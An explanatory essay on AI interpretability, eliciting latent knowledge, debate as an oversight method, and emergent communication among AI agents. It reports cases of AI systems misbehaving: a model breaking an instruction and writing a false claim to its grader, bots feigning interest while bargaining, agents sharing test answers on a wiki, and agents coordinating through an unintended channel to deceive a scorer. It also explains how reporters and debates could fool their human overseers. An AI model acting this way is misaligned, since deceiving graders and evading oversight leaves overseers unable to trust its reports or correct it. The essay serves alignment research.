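Pierucci and colleagues point out that two systems could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate way to describe. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, which for a bat is a world of echoes. Two networks trained on sonar recordings might agree perfectly about distinctions that a bat would use but that no language has a word for.

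The networks in these studies also learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. Their agreement could come from the world, as Wentworth and Huh would expect, or from people's choices about what to photograph and write about. Either way, present-day models should share many human concepts. A system that learns mainly from its own experiments should still develop concepts people recognise if the agreement comes from the world, but it may not if the agreement comes from human data.

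AlphaZero is the closest to such a system, because it learned without human games. It rediscovered many human chess concepts, which supports Wentworth, though it was playing by rules that people invented. It also found ideas that were new to grandmasters, who learned them from it. This is what we would expect if there are many useful concepts in the world and people have found only some of them.

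### Olah's conjecture

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, about how the difficulty of understanding models might change as they improve. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are harder because they need real concepts but lack the capacity to form clear ones. Models near human ability would be easier again, because they would form the clear concepts people use. Beyond human ability, models would get steadily harder to understand as they formed better concepts that people lack.

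Later evidence supports the middle of this curve better than the end. Swapping hidden intermediate steps worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, as the conjecture predicts for models approaching human ability, and about as often in Opus 4.5 as in Sonnet 4.5. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produced less accurate reconstructions than the NLAs for two weaker Haiku models, but its descriptions were the most informative on four of five tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the three NLAs had different amounts of training. Neither comparison shows that language models are becoming harder to interpret because their concepts are becoming stranger.

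Chess is a better place to look for the decline because machines surpassed people at it long ago. Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers of a strong chess network. Schut and colleagues found unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero's late layers and taught them to grandmasters. Both results fit the conjecture, although the grandmasters' progress suggests that some of the difficulty is temporary.

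A proper test would apply one method, with the same amount of training, to a series of models that differed only in ability. Saved versions of AlphaZero, ranging from beginner to far better than any person, would suit this test. Language models are harder to place on the curve because they don't surpass people at everything at once. A model that proves theorems no person could prove may still be worse than a child at some everyday task, so its mathematical concepts could be getting stranger while its other concepts are still getting clearer.

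### A mind behind the persona

Even if a model's concepts are familiar, its character might not be. Olah has since proposed an account of that character with Marks and Lindsey, called the persona selection model, which Pierucci and colleagues summarise. On this account, a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of people and characters in its training text. Later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. People can then use roughly the same ideas about beliefs, goals and habits to predict the assistant's behaviour as they would to predict a person's.

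The Shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is at the other extreme. It holds that the underlying network is an agent in its own right that only plays the part of the assistant, and that the network's psychology and goals could be "alien or inscrutable". The three researchers include this view as a hypothesis to test their account against.

Models have thoughts that the assistant doesn't express. During training, Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos Preview to do a task without macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The NLA described that line as an attempt to mislead the grader, though the model never wrote that this was its aim. The concealment is worrying, but people are familiar with this kind of deception.

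The Jacobian lens gives some evidence about whose thoughts these are. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that produces the assistant. After this training, the assistant's reactions, such as sympathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played another character, the lens often showed the word "fictional". This looks like the assistant keeping track of a role, which fits the persona selection model. However, the lens could not have shown a goal that had no word for it.

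Researchers could look for such a goal through its effects, by having a model play many different characters and searching for activity that stays the same in all of them and steers what each one does. That activity might only represent the rules of grammar, in which case they would learn nothing about a hidden agent. But if it pushed every character towards the same unexplained outcome, the Shoggoth view would have its first real support, even before anyone could explain the outcome's purpose.

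## The guarded diamond: getting a machine to report what it knows

A description of a model's activations can sound right but be false, and so can the model's own answer to a direct question. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this problem as a thought experiment about a diamond.

### The vault and its camera

An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond in a building full of locks, sensors and other machinery. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they can't work the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they leave that to the AI. It decides what to do in three steps:

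1. A part called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. Another part, which has learned from people's ratings of such videos, scores the prediction.
3. The AI tries many sequences in this way and carries out the one with the best score.

A video that shows the diamond on its pedestal scores well even if a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The search could settle on actions that let this happen, and people who saw only the video would approve. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough search might find a plan that makes the footage from all of them look right.

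The predictor must in some sense know about the trick, since it could hardly predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft unless something in its computation represented how that happens. The owners need only one ordinary fact from it, whether the diamond is still in the room. If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting this answer eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is what a system knows but doesn't show in its output.

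### Two reporters with the same marks

The obvious approach is to add a reporter that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. Nobody can supply correct answers for thefts that fool everyone, so the owners train the reporter on cases where they are sure what happened and hope it will also answer honestly in cases where they are not.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* works out from the predictor's computation whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

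| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond is there | There | There |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | Diamond is there | Gone | There |

The two reporters disagree only about the perfect picture, and the owners can't label that case correctly in the training data because it fools them too. Any labelling mistakes favour the wrong reporter. If the owners mislabel 20 videos out of 10,000, the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99.8%.

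*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In its example, an AI reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Someone asks it whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. Developers can reward only what they can check, so an AI that predicts their verdict gets the same reward as one that reports its own best guess.

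The theorem rules out certainty, but training might still usually produce an honest reporter if honesty happened to be easier to learn. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine what goes on inside the system, as several of the proposed fixes for the SmartVault do.

### Three fixes and how each could fail

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a possible situation in which that training would produce the human simulator or something equally bad. One plausible situation is enough to defeat the proposal. They chose this severe standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail suddenly on stronger ones.

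One proposal is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software weaknesses in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated the viewer would now lose marks, but one that imitated a person thorough enough to check all hundred would not. That reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human has discovered.

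Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator needs a model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the machine's concepts and human ones. The breaker replies that the dictionary may be enormous. If the predictor tracks particles, the rule for turning their positions into "there are two people in the room" could be more complicated than a model of a human viewer. The dictionary may also keep growing as machines improve, while the model of the viewer stays the same size.

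A cleverer proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor has to compute that the thief takes the diamond before it can compute what the camera shows afterwards. A direct translator could therefore answer early, but a human simulator would have to wait for the finished video, so the builder penalises late answers. The breaker imagines a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if the tampering has worked. Once the tampering has worked, people will believe that the diamond is safe, though the thief may not have decided whether to take it. A reporter can therefore answer sooner than an honest one if it says "safe" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

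These situations show only that the methods could fail, and real machines may not resemble the ones the breaker imagines. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some solution would work in every case. A recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and then asks it to answer as it would for an ideal one. This would work if the model treats the ideal evaluator as someone who knows the truth, but not if it treats the ideal evaluator as a very observant person who has never heard of the weakness in the transistors.

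### What "the diamond" means to a machine

A direct translator needs the predictor to contain information that can be put into the owners' terms. In the simplest case, the predictor records what is at every point in space, while the owners describe the diamond as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the points the diamond occupies and checks which description fits them.

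The task is harder if there is an ontology mismatch, where the machine and the owners divide the world into different basic things. The machine might represent only atoms, for instance, and not objects. An owner would say the diamond is still there if it has lost a few atoms, but not if an atom-for-atom replica has replaced it. To respect this distinction, the translator has to track where the atoms came from as well as what is on the pedestal now. Christiano and colleagues worry more about untidy mismatches, in which parts of the machine's model don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

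A mismatch is also a problem for the idea of teaching people what the machine knows so that they can label the hard cases. AI assistants could help them do the necessary science, but training a network may turn up useful patterns with far less work than it takes to explain them scientifically. People might instead adopt the machine's model of the world as it stands. They could then predict every video, but if the model contained nothing called a diamond, they still wouldn't know whether one was in the room.

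Christiano and colleagues think this could be temporary. They imagine aliens handing humanity the program that runs our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to write it, but only a few years of watching it run to locate themselves in it. If the machine's concepts are similar, people haven't learned them yet but could do so much faster than they could have discovered them.

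The same mismatch can arise inside a single machine when it revises its model of what the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its goal refers to things that its new model may not include, so it has to reinterpret the goal before it can plan.

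De Blanc's proposed remedy is to match each state in the new model with the states in the old one that behave most like it. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, and then discovers that there are five. A computer search looked for the matching that best let each model predict what the other predicts. The value of a new cell is then

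new value = sum of (share of the match × value of the old cell)

The search matched the two ends of the long corridor with the two ends of the short one, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. It matched the middle cell of the long corridor about half with the short corridor's second cell and half with its third. Less obviously, if the goal had been to stand in the second cell, standing in the middle of the long corridor would count as about half a success.

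De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also benefits from the two corridors behaving almost identically. But in the vault, the owners' model and the machine's make different predictions in exactly the cases that matter, where a theft succeeds by means the owners don't know about.

A designer could avoid the translation by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't change when the agent's theory does. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might then manipulate its sensors, as the vault example shows. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* gives a related reason. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one, a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures barely show. The person rates the worlds about equally, but would strongly prefer the one without the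 genocide if they knew about it.

Wentworth concludes that human values concern things in people's models of the world, and nobody observes most of these things directly. Some of them may not exist. A man might want his ancestors' spirits to be at peace, and a machine whose model contains no spirits can't check whether they are. To serve him well, it would have to work out what he would want if he came to share its view, which depends on him and not on what "spirit" means.

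### Judging an argument one could not have made

The main reply to this is that people can often judge reasoning they couldn't have produced. A mathematician who couldn't have found a proof can still have a computer check it. No such checker exists for most questions about the world, but a second AI could look for mistakes in the first one's argument and point them out.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The aim is to let a person settle a long argument by checking a small part of it. If an argument has 1,048,576 steps, one AI can claim that both halves are correct, and the other can choose the half it thinks contains a mistake. After 20 such choices, only one step is left for the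 person to judge.

Debates about real work would be less tidy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe one about a large program. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, the author traces through the function, and the critic objects to how it uses a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The person can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

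This depends on the honest debater being able to find the mistake. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described how a dishonest one can prevent that. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its makers built to be hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but a dishonest debater could argue:

1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

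The honest debater knows that one of the first two claims is false, but it might have to factor the number to know which one. The dishonest debater can then split either claim into smaller ranges and do the same again. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, meaning one that both sides know contains an error neither can find.

They found the same problem in debates between people about physics, and could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. A debater defending a wrong answer argues for a series of relevant, independent claims, each with about a 50% chance of being true. After ten claims, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.1%, but neither debater knows which are false.

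Conversely, an honest expert may have enough experience to justify 90% confidence in an answer, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This would be more common with concepts the layperson hasn't learned, because an argument that is short in the expert's terms becomes very long without them.

### Putting odds on the weak points

The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't require the honest side to find the false claim. The two AIs, Alice and Bob, proceed like this:

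1. Alice splits a claim into a few smaller ones.
2. Bob gives the probability that each is true.
3. Alice chooses one whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. Suppose one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, and after another round of the same kind, by only about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from obfuscation. If Alice is honest and Bob keeps doubting true claims, the final human verdict shows that he was wrong, and later rounds count for more.

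The guarantee holds only if Alice knows the answer to every smaller claim in an honest argument and Bob has roughly the same knowledge and computing power as Alice. Bob's workload grows very fast with the number of claims. By the theorem's formula, splitting a claim into ten parts instead of five could multiply that workload by about 65,000.

The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that the conclusion can't hinge on small changes in the evidence. If each piece of evidence has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

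chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

and the argument is stable when ρ is small. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies favour it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is about 66/17, or roughly 4. If only 50 studies favour the drug, a single error reverses the result and ρ is 50. A proof in which each of 100 steps is essential has a ρ of 100.

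Alice loses if she can't find a stable argument, even if she is telling the truth. This protects people from false claims, but it could also deprive them of many true ones. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and later co-authors found and fixed the error. Beth Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. She added that even a better method might not solve ELK completely, because there may be no argument people can understand for some of what models know.

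In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob's job is simpler. He can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few claims, or he can pick one of the claims at random, with calculated odds, and continue with that. When ρ is 4 and the debate goes five levels deep, he catches a lie at least once in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average. A few thousand debates would probably be enough, whereas splitting every claim into 99 parts at each level would produce about 9.5 billion claims to check. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they use people only as a source of verdicts. So unless researchers can assume more about human judgement, better rules won't help with arguments that have no stable form.

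### What experiments have found

Prover-estimator debate has yet to work in practice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small language models to play Alice and Bob in debates about reading-comprehension questions. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. The models had only 1 to 8 billion weights and failed even without deliberate obfuscation, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the method would stop such obfuscation.

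Simpler debates do help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific topic, read AI arguments, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken view of the topic.

| Who judged, and how | Correct before | Correct after |
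|---|---|---|
| People, two AIs debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The adviser argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in a similar position when they ask one AI a question and decide whether to accept its answer. The lack of improvement with a single adviser is therefore discouraging. Debate did help, but only modestly, given that a coin toss would be right half the time. An owner who wanted to know whether the diamond was there would need a much better judge.

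A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compared several methods of supervision. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between supervisor and AI, but every method did worse as the AI got stronger. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a judge can reach a correct verdict and still be left with misleading impressions. A debater might truthfully prove that the diamond is safe while steering the judge away from asking about the emeralds.

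Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried to extract knowledge directly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, they trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One learned from 500 examples to give advice suited to a user of a particular sex while denying that it knew the user's sex. Another learned from 300 conversations to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The most effective methods included starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and letting it continue. Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

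A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know something. But these secrets involved ordinary human concepts, and the researchers told the guessing model what kind of secret to look for. When it guessed the user's sex, it had only two options. The researchers could also check every guess, because they had planted the secrets. The vault's owners have no answer to check against, and they may not share the machine's concepts.

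### If the reasons stay out of reach

If some of a machine's thoughts were unlearnable for humans, no debate could get a judge to agree with its reasons, because the judge couldn't understand the claims in them. An honest reporter would still be useful when the result was an ordinary fact, such as that the diamond was gone. If the result itself involved an unlearnable concept, the reporter could at best give an approximation, perhaps that the owners would object to the plan if they understood it.

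Barnes and Christiano already expected that many important decisions would have no argument short or robust enough for debate. For these, they thought, people might have to trust what a model had learned from its training instead of checking each decision. Airports trust sniffer dogs this way. A dog can't explain why it sat down beside a suitcase, but its handlers have tested it with many hidden samples and know how often it finds them. Alignment would similarly depend on tested dispositions, such as reliably reporting bad news and stopping when told to.

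The vault's owners could test the reporter by staging thefts. If it reported all of 3,000 independent thefts correctly, they could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about one in 1,000 thefts of the same kind. The kind matters because a human simulator would pass every test in which a viewer could see the theft. A machine that could tell the tests from real thefts might also behave differently during a real one.

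A better test would withhold some evidence from the people who supply the training answers. The owners could install a second camera, hide its footage from those people, and later stage thefts that only the second camera catches. If the predictor could work out what had happened, a direct translator would report the theft, while a simulator of the first camera's viewers would report that the diamond was safe. Passing would show that the reporter could reveal things those people hadn't seen. It would be weaker evidence that the reporter would reveal a trick no camera could catch.

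How much trust such tests justify depends on how much harm a failure would do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, relies on several additions to debate, including a solution to obfuscated arguments and continued training while the system is in use, and still covers only low-stakes settings. Owners who followed the same approach would first let the machine guard an insured diamond, and wait much longer before letting it guard anything they couldn't replace.

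## Agents talking among themselves

When AI systems talk mainly to each other, people don't have to understand what they say, so the systems could develop languages and customs of their own. Reports that this has already happened date back to 2017, starting with two bargaining bots at Facebook.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained neural networks to negotiate. Two bots saw the same few books, hats and balls and had to divide them. Each bot had its own private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. If the two recorded different deals, both got nothing.

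The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers had them practise against each other and strengthened whatever led to high scores. When both bots learned from this practice, their messages drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore let only one bot learn and kept the other as a fixed imitation of a person.

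A month later, news stories claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. The evidence was a few garbled lines in which a bot kept repeating "to me". The repetition may have meant something, such as how many balls the bot wanted, or it may have been noise. Nobody had panicked, and the paper had already described the drift in one sentence as a technical problem with a simple solution. The researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could bargain with people.

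The solution worked well enough that few people who later negotiated with the bots seemed to realise they were talking to machines. The bots had also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later. This deception, carried out in ordinary English, deserved more attention than the garbled lines.

### Codes that only have to work

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied bots that started with no language. One bot saw an object, such as a green dotted square. There were 64 possible objects, made by combining four colours, four styles and four shapes. The other bot couldn't see the object and had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape. For two rounds, the bots took turns sending one symbol each, using symbols that had no meaning at the start. They earned a shared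 reward if the second bot gave the right answer.

The bots always learned to play almost perfectly with the objects they had practised on, but the codes depended on the rules:

- With 64 symbols each, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions. It gave each object its own code, such as 14 followed by 31 for a filled red triangle. On objects they had not practised with, the bots succeeded only 25.6% of the time.
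- With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, the code was still hard to interpret, because the second answer meant nothing without the first.
- With only 4 symbols for answers, and no memory of the first round for the answering bot, each symbol acquired a stable meaning. After a question about colour, for example, "1" always meant blue.

In the last case, a person with a small table of meanings could predict a conversation about an object the bots had never discussed.

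A rough count shows how little the reward does to favour such orderly codes. Suppose that a message has three symbols, with four options for each. That gives 64 possible messages for 64 objects, and there are

64! ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸⁹

ways to pair them up, all of which identify every object perfectly. In only 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 of these does each position in the message stand for one property, as separate words for colour, style and shape would. Training doesn't pick a code at random, but any of these codes would earn full marks on familiar objects.

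This also explains why Facebook's solution worked. A message earns a reward if the partner responds to it usefully. When both partners are learning, they can adapt to each other, so almost any consistent code will work. But a partner that imitates people and never changes responds usefully only to messages close to human language.

### The first translator of neuralese

Some bots pass each other lists of numbers instead of symbols. According to Baronchelli's *Neuralese in plain English* (2026), Jacob Andreas and colleagues tentatively suggested the name "neuralese" for such messages in 2017. The word only later came to cover reasoning that a single model does without words.

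*Translating Neuralese* (2017) presents a translator for the messages bots send each other. It chooses the human phrase that would give a listener beliefs about the speaker's situation closest to those the bot's message produces. Suppose a robot car's message makes a listener think there is an 80% chance that the car is at the north junction and a 20% chance that it is at the south one. If "north" would produce beliefs of 90% and 10%, and "OK" would leave them at 50% and 50%, the translator chooses "north". A conventional translator would instead pair the message with whatever people tend to say in the same situation, which could turn a precise message into "OK" simply because people say "OK" so often.

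This method recovered the content of messages better than the conventional one and helped people and bots work together. But it chose from a fixed list of human phrases, so it would have assigned the nearest phrase even to a message with no human equivalent.

The early codes were therefore untranslated, but researchers found that they described ordinary things: colours, shapes and positions. Language models, by contrast, already share English and many other languages when they begin talking to each other.

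### Names that nobody chose

The naming game is a simple way to study how a group comes to share a word. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) traces it to experiments by Luc Steels in the 1990s and to later models by Andrea Baronchelli and others, in which simulated populations agreed on a vocabulary without central control.

In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it, in groups of 24 to 200. Each round went roughly like this:

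1. The experimenters paired two agents at random.
2. Each picked a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't.
4. Each remembered its own last few rounds and used them to choose next time.

Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a group, but each group settled on one name. Once a name got ahead by luck, an agent that used it was more likely to match its partner. For example, if 40% of agents use one name and the rest are spread evenly over nine others, an agent matches its partner about 40% of the time with the leading name and only about 7% of the time with any other. Groups also tended to favour particular names even when single agents had shown no preference, and a small minority that stuck to another name could sometimes get everyone else to switch to it.

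The conventions were new, but the names came from the experimenters' list, and anyone could learn the winning name by watching a few rounds. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), agents agreed on a vocabulary for unfamiliar objects that had no names, which a person could also learn by looking at the same objects.

Ordinary words can be more misleading than invented ones. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. The agents labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", though they had no information about colour. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. Knowing the usual meaning of "red" would not help someone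 reading the transcript work out which object it referred to.

In a similar case, agents in a simulated town used "clean null" for a claim that someone had tested properly and found to have no effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool, so a reader would have to find out what counted as a proper test in that tool to understand the code. Baronchelli and his colleagues tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages and found that most never spread beyond the place where they started.

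### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025 Anthropic described what happened when it connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and let them talk without a task. Nearly every conversation turned to the nature of consciousness. By the thirtieth turn most had moved on to cosmic unity and gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this.

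Feedback is a likely explanation. Two copies of one model share every small tendency, so each reply can amplify the last, as a microphone too close to its loudspeaker turns a faint hum into a howl. If each reply were 10% more mystical than the message before it, thirty replies would make the conversation about 17 times as mystical (1.1³⁰). There is also little to make two agreeable assistants with no task change the subject.

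This theme was the model's own in the sense that nobody at Anthropic chose it. But the Sanskrit, the gratitude and the idea that all things are one come from human religious writing, and a reader of popular books on meditation would have recognised most of it.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026 and became famous within days. In *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described posts about whether agents should treat Claude as a god and about how it feels to switch from one underlying model to another, along with cryptocurrency scams. He compared reading the site to reading Reddit "if 90% of the posters were aliens pretending to be humans". He expects people to come across more and more conversations between machines in languages people don't understand, about concepts alien to them.

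The agents founded a lobster-themed religion. Its name for a follower, "crustafarian", spread to more than 80 of the site's communities, and over 521 agents adopted it, according to *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026). The word is a pun on "Rastafarian", so most English speakers can guess its origin.

People shaped these conversations more than the early reports suggested. Each agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the agents are more like programmable characters than independent actors. But owners can leave them a lot of freedom, and it isn't clear how strictly the files control them. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran agents that activated every 20 minutes and followed a written seven-step routine.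 The first step told them to reply to any comments on their posts, so they appeared sociable partly because they were following instructions.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at when they posted. An agent on a timer posts at even intervals, while one that a person keeps prompting posts irregularly. The measure is

variation = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

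Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts by their mean measures how irregular the timing is. Gaps of 19, 20, 20 and 21 minutes give about 0.04, and gaps of 2, 5, 90 and 303 minutes give about 1.2. About 37% of authors had irregular timing. An outage allowed a check on whether this reflected human control, because owners had to log their agents back in afterwards. Irregular authors made up 88% of those who returned in the first six hours, as one would expect if people were directing them.

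Four of six viral phenomena, including the talk of AI consciousness, began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement. The site's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Irregular timing does not prove human involvement, since a server fault can also disrupt a timer. But people probably produced much of the most famous evidence of a machine society.

Even so, agents can arrive at the subject of consciousness without people raising it. Two copies of Claude had done so, and *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) finds that Moltbook agents often turn discussions of other topics toward AI identity or meaning. The agents also socialized less than the site's volume of posts suggests. When one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never returned the interaction, and mutual exchanges were 23 times rarer than in human social networks.

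### Copying on a German wiki

Agents have also gathered on sites not built for them. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a small German wiki, and they used it to pass each other questions and answers. Each agent ran for an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the wiki's pages.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, could see both what the agents wrote and what had been on display when they wrote it. The agents mostly copied, in proportion to what they saw. If a fifth of the recent user names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. For a choice between two ways of writing something, A and B, the rule was

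chance of A = a + (1 − a − b) × (share of A on the page)

where a is the chance of writing A after seeing only B, and b is the reverse. For instance, some agents called the fourth question "R4" and others "#4". An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" about 5% of the time. If b was 4%, an agent on a page where 80% of the uses were "R4" would write "R4" with a chance of 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%.

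Fashions in names came and went within days. A simple model reproduced them by having newcomers copy 93% of the parts of their names from recent arrivals and invent the other 7%. It predicted 252 different parts, and the record contains 256. The model doesn't assume that anyone prefers one name to another. Researchers have used the same kind of model to describe fashions in babies' names.

Much of human culture spreads this way, but this is culture at its simplest. It also makes such a group easy to steer. De Marzo and colleagues point out that whoever writes first, even with no access to the models, can set the convention for everyone who arrives later. Import AI (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the episode, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more sites where agents had gathered.

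### The message board of July 2026

A much more elaborate case followed in July, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, many of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate. One agent stuck on an impossible exercise noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software and that other agents could see their names. It named one zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. The "zz" made the message appear at the top of the list, the middle part identified the exercise, and "no consumer" meant that nothing in the target program used the output of the bug the agent was supposed to exploit.

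Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

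Most of the messages shared information or ideas (about 37,000) or asked for something (about 19,000). The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They called an agent that had already seen its answer "poisoned". Hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer. The board's largest projects were based on the shared belief that it read transcripts, but OpenAI's scorer never did.

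Agents spread work by delegating it to one another. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the chief organiser. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercises but might help the others. One reluctant volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain what looks like loyalty.

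Personal inboxes became a custom among the agents. One agent created the first on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first inbox, found the main list too crowded, so it made its own inbox and asked others to reply there. It then tried to leave a message in a colleague's inbox, but the colleague didn't have one. Some hours later the colleague used the second agent's inbox, and it eventually made its own. The next morning an agent looked at a third inbox, decided to follow "this new convention", and created one that eventually collected 124 entries.

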